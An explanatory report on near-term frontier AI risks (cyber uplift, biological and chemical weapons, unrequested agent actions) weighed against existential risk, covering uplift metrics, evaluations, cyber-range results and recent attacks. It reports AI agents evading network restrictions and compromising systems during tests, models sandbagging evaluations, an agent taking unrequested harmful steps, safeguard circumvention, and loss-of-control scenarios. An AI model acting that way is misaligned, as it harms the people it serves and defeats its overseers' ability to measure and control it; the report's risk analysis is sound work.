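# Near-term risks from frontier AI (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unrequested actions) and how they are weighed against existential risk

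## What are the three near-term risks, and what makes a risk existential?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. That breadth makes them useful, but it also makes it hard to keep them from helping with dangerous work. Breaking into computer systems, for example, takes largely the same skills as securing them. Governments and AI companies give priority to three risks: AI helping people carry out cyberattacks, AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems taking consequential actions nobody asked for. Critics of these priorities argue that human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over AI, deserves equal or greater weight. The disagreement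 is partly about facts and partly a result of using a few words loosely.

Most people know frontier AI as a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and carries out many steps by itself, using software tools such as a web browser or an email account. Developers add safeguards to both, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit some functions to vetted customers.

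Filters and access limits work only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Anyone can then run the model or alter it. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out, attackers who use a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, beyond anyone's oversight. (Their report is a review of the science for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts.)

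### Misuse and unrequested actions

The first risk is cyberattacks. Suppose a man who cannot program has a grudge against the dental practice that fired him. An AI model writes him a believable email to the receptionist and an attachment that locks the patient records when she opens it. The model lets him do in an evening what he would otherwise have had to hire a criminal to do or spend a year learning.

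AI could similarly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A biological weapon is a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium, or a toxin of biological origin, that someone releases to cause illness or death. A chemical weapon uses toxic chemicals. For example, a member of a small, angry sect who has instructions for a poison but has failed three times to make it could describe his attempts to a chatbot and learn what he did wrong. Policy documents usually name the two kinds of weapon together, but their worst cases differ because a contagious pathogen, unlike a chemical, can multiply and keep spreading after its release.

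Unrequested actions are consequential steps an AI system takes that its user or operator neither asked for nor permitted. For example, if a café owner gives an agent access to her accounts and tells it to cut her monthly bills, it might cancel her fire insurance.

The three risks differ mainly in whether a person intends the harm. Cyberattacks and weapons are cases of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, whereas nobody in the café meant any. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 paper on the design of laboratory trials, says that an AI capability is neutral in itself and becomes risky only through the intentions and actions of an actor. This fits the dental practice well, but it fits the café only if the agent itself counts as the actor.

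In a much larger case with the same structure, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at the developer OpenAI got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. The incident also shows that the risk categories overlap, because the agents did damage without a human hacker, using the same skills that worry people about misuse.

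The division matters because the remedies differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches intentional harm with measures such as checking customers' identities and detecting malicious users, and unintentional harm with clearer accountability and analysis of what failed. The café owner, for example, would pass any identity check. Some cases are mixed. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, which would be misuse with the consequences of a runaway agent.

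### Uplift: how much difference does the AI make?

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of doing something harmful, compared with the same person using other available means. A model's ability to explain how to break into a network does not show that it provides uplift, since a textbook can explain it too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses open documents, search engines and ordinary software as the baseline. Some companies build the same comparison into a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for weapons as "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools.

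*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contradictory definitions of uplift. For the research organisation RAND, it covers any improvement in human performance from access to AI. For the UK's AI safety institute, it concerns harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI has applied the word to differences between one version of a model and the next. A reader who sees an uplift figure therefore has to find out what was compared.

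Let p0 be a person's chance of success with the baseline tools and p1 the chance with the AI system added. Then:

- absolute uplift = p1 − p0
- relative uplift = p1 / p0
- expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 50 people a year each attempt an attack once, and AI raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The relative uplift is threefold, and the absolute uplift is 0.2 percentage points. Expected successes rise from 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year to 50 × 0.003 = 0.15 a year, or from one every twenty years to about one every seven. It is accurate to say either that AI triples the danger or that it adds a fifth of a percentage point to each attempt's chance of success.

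Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison across tasks that are scored differently. When the baseline chance is zero, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that someone previously incapable has become a threat. That warning is useful, but it would be the same for a rise from zero to one in a billion as for a rise from zero to one in two, so the absolute figure has to be reported too.

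The choice of baseline can affect the measured uplift as much as the model does. If the people in the example had only a library, their chance of success might be 0.05%, and the same AI system would give sixfold uplift. If they already had an older open-weight model that raised their chance to 0.25%, the new one would give uplift of only 1.2. The second comparison is fair to the company releasing the new model because it isolates what the release adds, but using it for every release can hide a trend. Six successive models that each give uplift of 1.2 over the previous one would together roughly triple the chance of success, though none would look like a large step.

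AI can also increase the other two terms of the formula, the number of attempts and the damage per success. It can add attempts by bringing in attackers who would not otherwise have tried or by letting each attacker try more often. The table extends the invented example, starting at $10 million of damage per success.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected successes a year | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
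|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline tools only | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| AI raises the chance of success | 50 | 0.3% | 0.15 | $10 million | $1.5 million |
| AI also doubles the attempts | 100 | 0.3% | 0.30 | $10 million | $3 million |
| AI also raises the damage by half | 100 | 0.3% | 0.30 | $15 million | $4.5 million |

Harm rises ninefold, but a study that measured only success rates would show a threefold rise. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built such models for nine types of cyberattack, splitting attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes. None of the four factors was the main driver across the nine. Language models playing the part of experts produced most of the estimates, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, so the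 models' structure is more useful than their output.

Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Modest help at every step can therefore produce a large ratio. If ten steps each have a 50% chance, the attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time. Raising each chance to 56%, a change a user would barely notice, roughly triples that figure to 0.3%. But if one hard step has a 1% chance and AI doesn't help with it, the whole attack can't have more than a 1% chance, however easy the other nine become.

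Uplift has no clear meaning for unrequested actions, because there is no would-be attacker to compare with and without AI. The formula needs only small changes: number of tasks × chance that a task leads to a harmful unrequested step × damage. If agents carry out ten million tasks a day, even a one-in-a-million chance per task means an average of ten such steps a day.

### What each kind of evidence can show

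Real values for these quantities are hard to obtain, so researchers rely on five kinds of evidence, which differ in how directly they relate to actual harm.

Question tests are the most distant. They ask a model a fixed list of questions, cost little and give a score that anyone can compare with last year's. The score shows what the model knows, or appears to know. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can use shortcuts to pick the right answer in a multiple-choice test, and that scores will be too high if the questions were in the training data. No human user takes part, so the score doesn't show what a person could do with the answers.

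Expert probing comes a little closer. Specialists either try to get dangerous help from a model, which is called red-teaming, or grade its answers for accuracy. This can reveal that safeguards fail, and an expert will notice a plausible answer that would not work in a laboratory. But Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop as soon as the model produces harmful text, so they don't test whether a user could act on it. The reports also rarely include what the same user could have done with a web search.

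Randomised trials measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to use either the AI system or ordinary tools, then comparing how well each group does. Random assignment matters because more capable or motivated people might otherwise choose the AI and make it look better than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the AI system alone, to find out whether the human contributes anything or only passes on the AI's work.

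Trials have two large weaknesses. The first is that participants cannot legally or ethically make real weapons, so they work on harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and researchers must argue that success at the substitute predicts success at the real thing. The second is that trials may need a very large number of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting any effect big enough to matter. Detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% in the example above with that probability would take about 13,000 people in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions at the usual 5% significance level. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of weapons-related uplift, including trials with 8, 10, 30 and 57 participants (CBRN stands for chemical, biological,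 radiological and nuclear). Trials of that size can work only with tasks at which a fair share of people succeed, usually single steps of a longer process. Even if such a trial finds "no significant difference", there may still be a large effect.

In a simulated attack, an AI system, with or without a human operator, attacks a practice computer network. This can show whether separate skills add up to a complete attack, which tests of single steps cannot show. However, the practice network may have no alert defenders, and the results have no human baseline unless human attackers try the same exercise. There is no full equivalent for biological weapons, because a faithful rehearsal would require making the weapon.

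Real incidents are the evidence closest to actual harm, followed by simulated attacks and then trials. One well-documented incident shows that something can happen outside a laboratory, which no number of question tests can do. But incidents don't show well how much the AI contributed, because nobody can rerun the attack without it. Bengio and colleagues also observe that an increase in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection. A sound trial is better proof of cause than either an incident or a simulated attack. Question tests and expert probing rank last both for closeness to harm and for proof of cause, and are best used as a cheap early warning that a more expensive study is needed.

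### Why a test can mislead in either direction

Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it could do if those safeguards failed. The result overstates the danger of the product the public can buy, but it is the right measurement for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards themselves. Written tests also leave out physical work. A would-be poisoner has to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out a delicate procedure, and some experts in the review by Bengio and colleagues think these barriers remain serious for novices. A model with a perfect score on a written test may therefore be no help with the hardest step.

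It is at least as easy to underestimate a model's ability. A tester who prompts a model badly or gives it no tools will record less ability than it has. Outsiders who built extra software around some models got more hacking ability out of them than pre-release tests had found. An automated test may count a run as a failure because the model got stuck where a human partner could have quickly helped it. In some experiments, models also scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging.

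A trial with human participants can also take months to plan, run and analyse, and the model it tested is often out of date by the time the results appear. If that model gave real uplift, newer, more capable models with similar safeguards probably do too, but a finding of no uplift is only weak reassurance about its successors.

### Severity and timing

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity can recover. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of the scale, and laws set their own numerical thresholds. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed perhaps 3 to 6% of the world's population, was a catastrophe in this sense because the world recovered. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be such a loss, even if most people survived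 it. Chin counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, as is common in the literature, but this report separates the terms so that "catastrophic" refers only to harm from which humanity can recover.

Loss of control also connects AI with existential risk. It is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term whenever people cannot reliably do these things, while Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

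Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Each generation could speed up work on the next, so abilities might grow faster than people can test them or adapt safeguards.

"Near-term" describes when a harm would happen, and "existential" describes how bad and lasting it would be. A risk can therefore be both, though public debate often treats the terms as opposites. Near-term and distant risks can each be either existential or recoverable, as these invented cases show.

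| | Humanity recovers | Humanity does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Within a few years | Criminals use an AI model to shut a region's hospitals for a week | A group uses AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone |
| Decades from now | A faulty agent halts freight across a continent | AI systems escape human control and people never regain it |

The table leaves out likelihood, and its cells are far from equally probable. Most of the harm people expect from the three priority risks is near-term but not existential (upper left). But biological weapons could conceivably pose an existential risk in the near term (upper right), and so could unrequested actions, if an agent that nobody can stop is capable enough. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement within a few years would move runaway AI systems from the bottom row to the top and regard their escape as both a near-term and an existential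 risk.

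## How much do AI systems help cyberattackers?

AI systems already make cyberattacks cheaper and faster, and the strongest models can now break into a fairly well-secured practice network without human help. Most of the real attacks that investigators have linked to AI were less sophisticated. They exploited old weaknesses that defenders knew how to fix, and AI helped the attackers find those weaknesses sooner and in more places. The evidence for cyber uplift (uplift in breaking into, damaging or stealing from computer systems) is therefore stronger in laboratory tests than in real attacks.

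### Where AI saves effort

Most attacks have about five stages. The attacker chooses a target, finds a flaw in its defences, uses the flaw to get in, spreads from the first computer to more valuable ones, and then steals data or demands money.

Choosing a target mostly involves reading to work out which firms can pay, what software they run and who answers their email. One person can research a few firms a day, while a group of AI agents can research thousands, so more firms become worth attacking. Suppose a gang has a 2% chance of earning a $50,000 ransom from a small furniture wholesaler, which makes the attack worth $1,000 on average. If the attack takes a week of a skilled hacker's time and costs $4,000, the gang leaves the wholesaler alone. If an agent can do the same work for $200, the gang attacks the wholesaler and every firm like it. Each attempt is as likely to succeed as before,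 but the gang makes many more of them.

Flaws range from an unnoticed programming mistake to a password that an employee left in a public file. Finding the mistake takes rare expertise and finding the password takes patience, and AI can supply some of both. Staff at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in November 2026 that AI can find in minutes a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

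To use a flaw, an attacker has to get an attack to work on the target's particular set-up, usually after many failures. An AI agent can make those attempts quickly and persistently. Spreading through the network is harder to automate, because the attacker has to explore unfamiliar systems and change plans when something doesn't work. Until recently, an experienced person had to do this by hand, perhaps for days.

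In the last stage of an attack, AI can search a million stolen documents for embarrassing ones and write a ransom demand in fluent Danish. It helps less with collecting the ransom, because the attackers still have to get the money past banks and police.

The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

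### What "task length" measures

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI set hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and normally ran each task ten times per model. On apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience, the best models succeeded less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about 50% of the time two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

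A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were, so AISI also reports the length of task a model can complete. The method has three steps:

- Experts do the tasks, or estimate how long they would take. AISI timed people on over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.
- The model attempts every task, and the testers record how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans.
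- The testers find the length at which the model would succeed a set share of the time, such as 80%. This is its time horizon.

AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it should succeed four times out of five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The figure measures the expert's time, not the model's. It also doesn't mean the model can do any 16 minutes of a hacker's work, because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for models, and some that take people a long time are easy for them.

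AISI's *Trends Report* estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, as its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained that May. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar pace in a separate study with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also compared its figure with results on general software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

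A doubling time of *d* months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so modest differences between estimates become large ones.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
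| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Progress soon appeared to outpace even the fastest of the hacking estimates. At 4.7 months per doubling, a time horizon of 16 minutes would take almost two years to reach eight and a half hours. About eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably completed five of the six.

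Six tasks are too few to support a precise new trend, and there were few human attempts to compare against. But AISI had also limited each model to only 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

### Attacks on practice networks

These tasks are self-contained puzzles, so AISI also has models attack whole practice networks, called cyber ranges. The *Trends Report* found that models were still poor at this. On one range with nine goals, models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three but seldom reached the other two.

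That weakness didn't last long. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Both ranges made the attack easier by starting the attacker with a foothold inside a small network that nobody was defending.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the results on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in for the models to find. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

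KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% (because 0.78¹² is about 0.05). All three models came out between July and November 2026, so the change from no successes to success in every completed run took a few months at most.

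The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median cost per success was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If the attack worked as well outside the laboratory, cost would not deter a gang from targeting the furniture wholesaler.

These results might not carry over to real company networks. Zero Energy has no security staff watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users, and it is smaller than most company networks. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

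The absence of security staff is probably the most important of these limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On avoiding detection it scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, though it was far better than Sol at breaking in. Being easy to detect limits the whole attack, at least where somebody is watching, but that gives little protection to a business with no IT staff, such as a small dental practice.

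Irregular also saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. The highest danger level in OpenAI's safety rules is Critical. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. Irregular's result is evidence against a Critical rating, but it shows only that one set of testers did not succeed.

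None of these studies randomly assigned people to attack with or without AI, so none directly measures how much AI helps attackers. This matters less for the strongest models. If a model can complete an attack alone, a novice with unrestricted access to it should do about as well as the model, and would have almost no chance without it. We would learn more from randomized trials with weaker models that need help from a capable person, and with skilled attackers, who may gain only speed.

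### Attacks in the world

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it linked to the Chinese state and called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, Claude mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, moved through the networks and analysed what it found. The company, which sells security products, concluded that an attacker no longer needs a human. That goes further than Anthropic's account, in which AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also sometimes reported login details that did not work.

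The case is unusually good evidence because Claude ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could see what the attackers asked for and what Claude did. People investigating a break-in usually have only the traces left on the victim's machines, and have to infer which tools the attacker used.

A year later, the warnings covered ordinary crime as well as espionage. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors. Attackers were running agent software, built by security professionals to test their clients' defences, on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to closed ones. Martin noted that one such tool was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same tool.

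The NCSC said the tools worked faster than people, searched more exhaustively, learned from failure at once and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses was new, and the tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. In the harm formula, AI was mainly raising the number of attempts.

Breach reports in Japan are one indication of how large that effect might be. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. One strength of the count is that it doesn't depend on guesses about the attackers' tools, but reports can also surge because of a single flaw in widely used software or because detection improves.

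On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Agencies in three countries have now described a rise that began at about the same time. Cheap models combined with ready-made attack software could plausibly be a shared cause, but investigators who expect to find AI may be quicker to report it. The attacks in all these warnings were directed by people, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face.

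### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. On the night of 26 November 2026, its staff detected an intrusion, and the department took a range of online services offline as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed that it had been deliberately attacked (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Nobody had publicly blamed AI at that point.

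The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that a cyberattack on the British government was AI-enabled. He first said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", and later in the same answer said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, pointed out that Downing Street's statement that day was weaker and said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI. The government has not named a suspect, said which agency made the assessment, or explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

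Canada made a similar statement about its own networks on the same day. Neither government has shown its evidence, as KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) observed.

Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker used AI, because attackers have used fast automated scripts for decades. Records of an intruder working around each unexpected obstacle within seconds would be much stronger evidence, since ordinary scripts can't do that and people can't do it so quickly. The government may have such records. Until it publishes them, its view that AI was involved is a reasonable guess, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the attack would have failed without AI.

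The known damage is also smaller than headlines might suggest. Pension and benefit payments continued, and the department found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although some affected systems held personal data. Universal credit, a benefit that millions of people receive, was back online after six days. Online services for pensions and disability payments were still down on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). The department caused much of the disruption itself by disconnecting its systems. That may well have been wise, but it means that an attack can cause serious disruption even if the attacker steals nothing.

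### Does AI favour attackers?

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. Owners can search their own source code before releasing a product, and a fix protects every customer who installs it. Security teams can also obtain closed models legally, while criminals have to get around the safeguards or use a weaker model.

Attackers have a simpler job than defenders because they need only one opening and don't mind if an attempt crashes a victim's system. Defenders have to test each fix before they install it, and they can't risk letting an AI agent reconfigure a hospital's network unsupervised. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New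 Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also warned that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. The alliance expected AI to reshape defence as well as attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

Counts of software flaws offer tentative evidence that AI helps defenders more than attackers. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Defenders probably account for much of it, since criminals seldom report the flaws they find. VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

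However, the number of flaws that attackers use has still doubled, because the total has doubled while the share has held steady. At 1.4%, attackers use about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 a year earlier. The number matters more than the share to IT managers, who have to find those 1,400 among twice as many flaws that attackers don't use. The figure may also rise, because attackers can exploit a flaw long after it was recorded.

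Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the speed of fixing varies widely. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year. It also reports that Microsoft credited language models for the volume. A rich company with thousands of engineers can evidently keep up with many discoveries in its own products.

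AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws much more than their repair. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that AI has found through its Glasswing programme. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and they have had little time to act on recent reports.

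Customers then have to install the fix. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that have been in old software for years, The Record reported. Attackers can also study what each update changed to find the flaw it fixes. If they need 20 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, a firm that installs fixes after 30 days is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, a firm with the same schedule is exposed for 28 days.

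AI therefore favours attackers against organisations that update slowly, at least for now. The case is much weaker for well-maintained software whose owner can find and fix flaws and deliver the fixes automatically. Defenders could gain the advantage over time as AI gets better at writing and testing fixes and new products ship with fewer flaws, but equipment that nobody updates will not benefit.

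### Would ordinary good practice be enough?

Focusing on AI arguably distracts from the familiar problem of poor basic security. In its November warning, the NCSC judged that standard good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If firms installed updates, removed forgotten accounts and required a second proof of identity at login, most of these attacks would fail whether or not the attackers used AI.

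This accurately describes the attacks up to late 2026, but it is a reason to worry less about AI only if organisations do what they have failed to do for years. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that many significant incidents still happen "because the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed in *Cyber chief* (2026). The British government admitted in January 2026 that its own approach to cybersecurity had failed, and accepted that it could not meet its target of securing every government organisation against known weaknesses by 2030.

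Organisations usually have mundane reasons for not updating their software. A hospital may own an expensive scanner that works only with an outdated operating system, and a small firm may have nobody assigned to install updates. Such organisations have often escaped harm because no skilled attacker had time for them. Cheap AI agents remove that protection, but the obstacles to updating remain.

The Zero Energy result also weakens the objection for future attacks. Two models got through that network every time they completed a run, even though it followed many recommended practices. The NCSC cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its standards. It added that such attacks would probably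 be noticeable, though defenders would still need to respond in time.

Good security practice is becoming more demanding. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to take everything they can off the internet and to fix what remains "within hours (rather than days)". It also considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. A firm that installs updates once a month would need new staff or new systems to patch within hours.

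### Why open-weight models limit safeguards

Safeguards on closed models make misuse harder but do not prevent it. When OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten attempts on GPT-6 Astra would still have about a 59% chance of at least one success. However, OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so repeated attempts should get harder.

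AISI's testers, posing as attackers, have found a way around the safeguards of every system they have tested. They reported that safeguards against biological misuse had improved much more than others. The time an expert needed to defeat them rose from 10 minutes on one model to more than 7 hours on another released six months later. Safeguards in other areas were often much easier to defeat.

Open-weight models are even harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards and, as AISI notes, the developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls. Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing harmful material from the training data. AISI described early evidence that this can work, though it was unsure how precise and effective the method would be.

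The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this on a large scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing the model on 23 October 2026 and its parameters on 4 November. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

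The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But without it Kimi would have gained 57.5 percentage points on its predecessor, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth. This is probably because hacking draws heavily on general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had every reason to keep improving. Anyone who downloads Kimi can also train it on the missing material. That takes more work than removing a refusal, because the user has to add knowledge to the model rather than unlock what is already there, so removing the material may still stop casual misuse.

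Kimi can't have started the rise in attacks that the NCSC dated to September, because Moonshot had not yet released it. Earlier open-weight models were already good enough for attackers looking for old weaknesses. The future abilities of such models are the larger concern. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects that during 2027 open-weight models will gain abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test, KBY Technologies reported.

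AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a new ability first appears and when it becomes cheap and widely available. Safeguards on closed models are useful mainly because they preserve this buffer, during which defenders can use the strongest models and most attackers cannot. A buffer of four to six months is long enough for a company such as Microsoft to fix thousands of flaws, but probably too short for a hospital to replace its scanner.

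## How much do AI systems help people make biological or chemical weapons?

AI systems already help people with no training in biology answer hard laboratory questions and write much better plans. Whether they help with the laboratory work itself is far less certain. In the only large trial, people using AI models from mid-2025 completed the core tasks about as rarely as people who had only the internet. Newer models avoid several of the mistakes that held those people back, but nobody has published a similarly large trial of them. A mass-casualty attack remains unlikely in any one year, but a contagious pathogen could kill so many people that even a small increase in the chance of an attack matters.

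### From intent to harm

Someone who wants to attack people with a disease or a poison has to plan which weapon to use and how to make and use it, obtain materials without alarming a supplier, produce the weapon, and deliver it to the victims while it still works. As with cyberattacks, help with one stage, such as planning, makes little difference if another, such as production, remains almost impossible.

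Planning a weapon depends mostly on knowledge that people can write down, and developers have trained their models on an enormous amount of it. Producing one also depends on skill that people learn by practice. A student can read in a minute that cells must stay free of contamination and still spoil every batch for a month. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge, and many have seen the need for it as the main protection against amateur weapon-makers.

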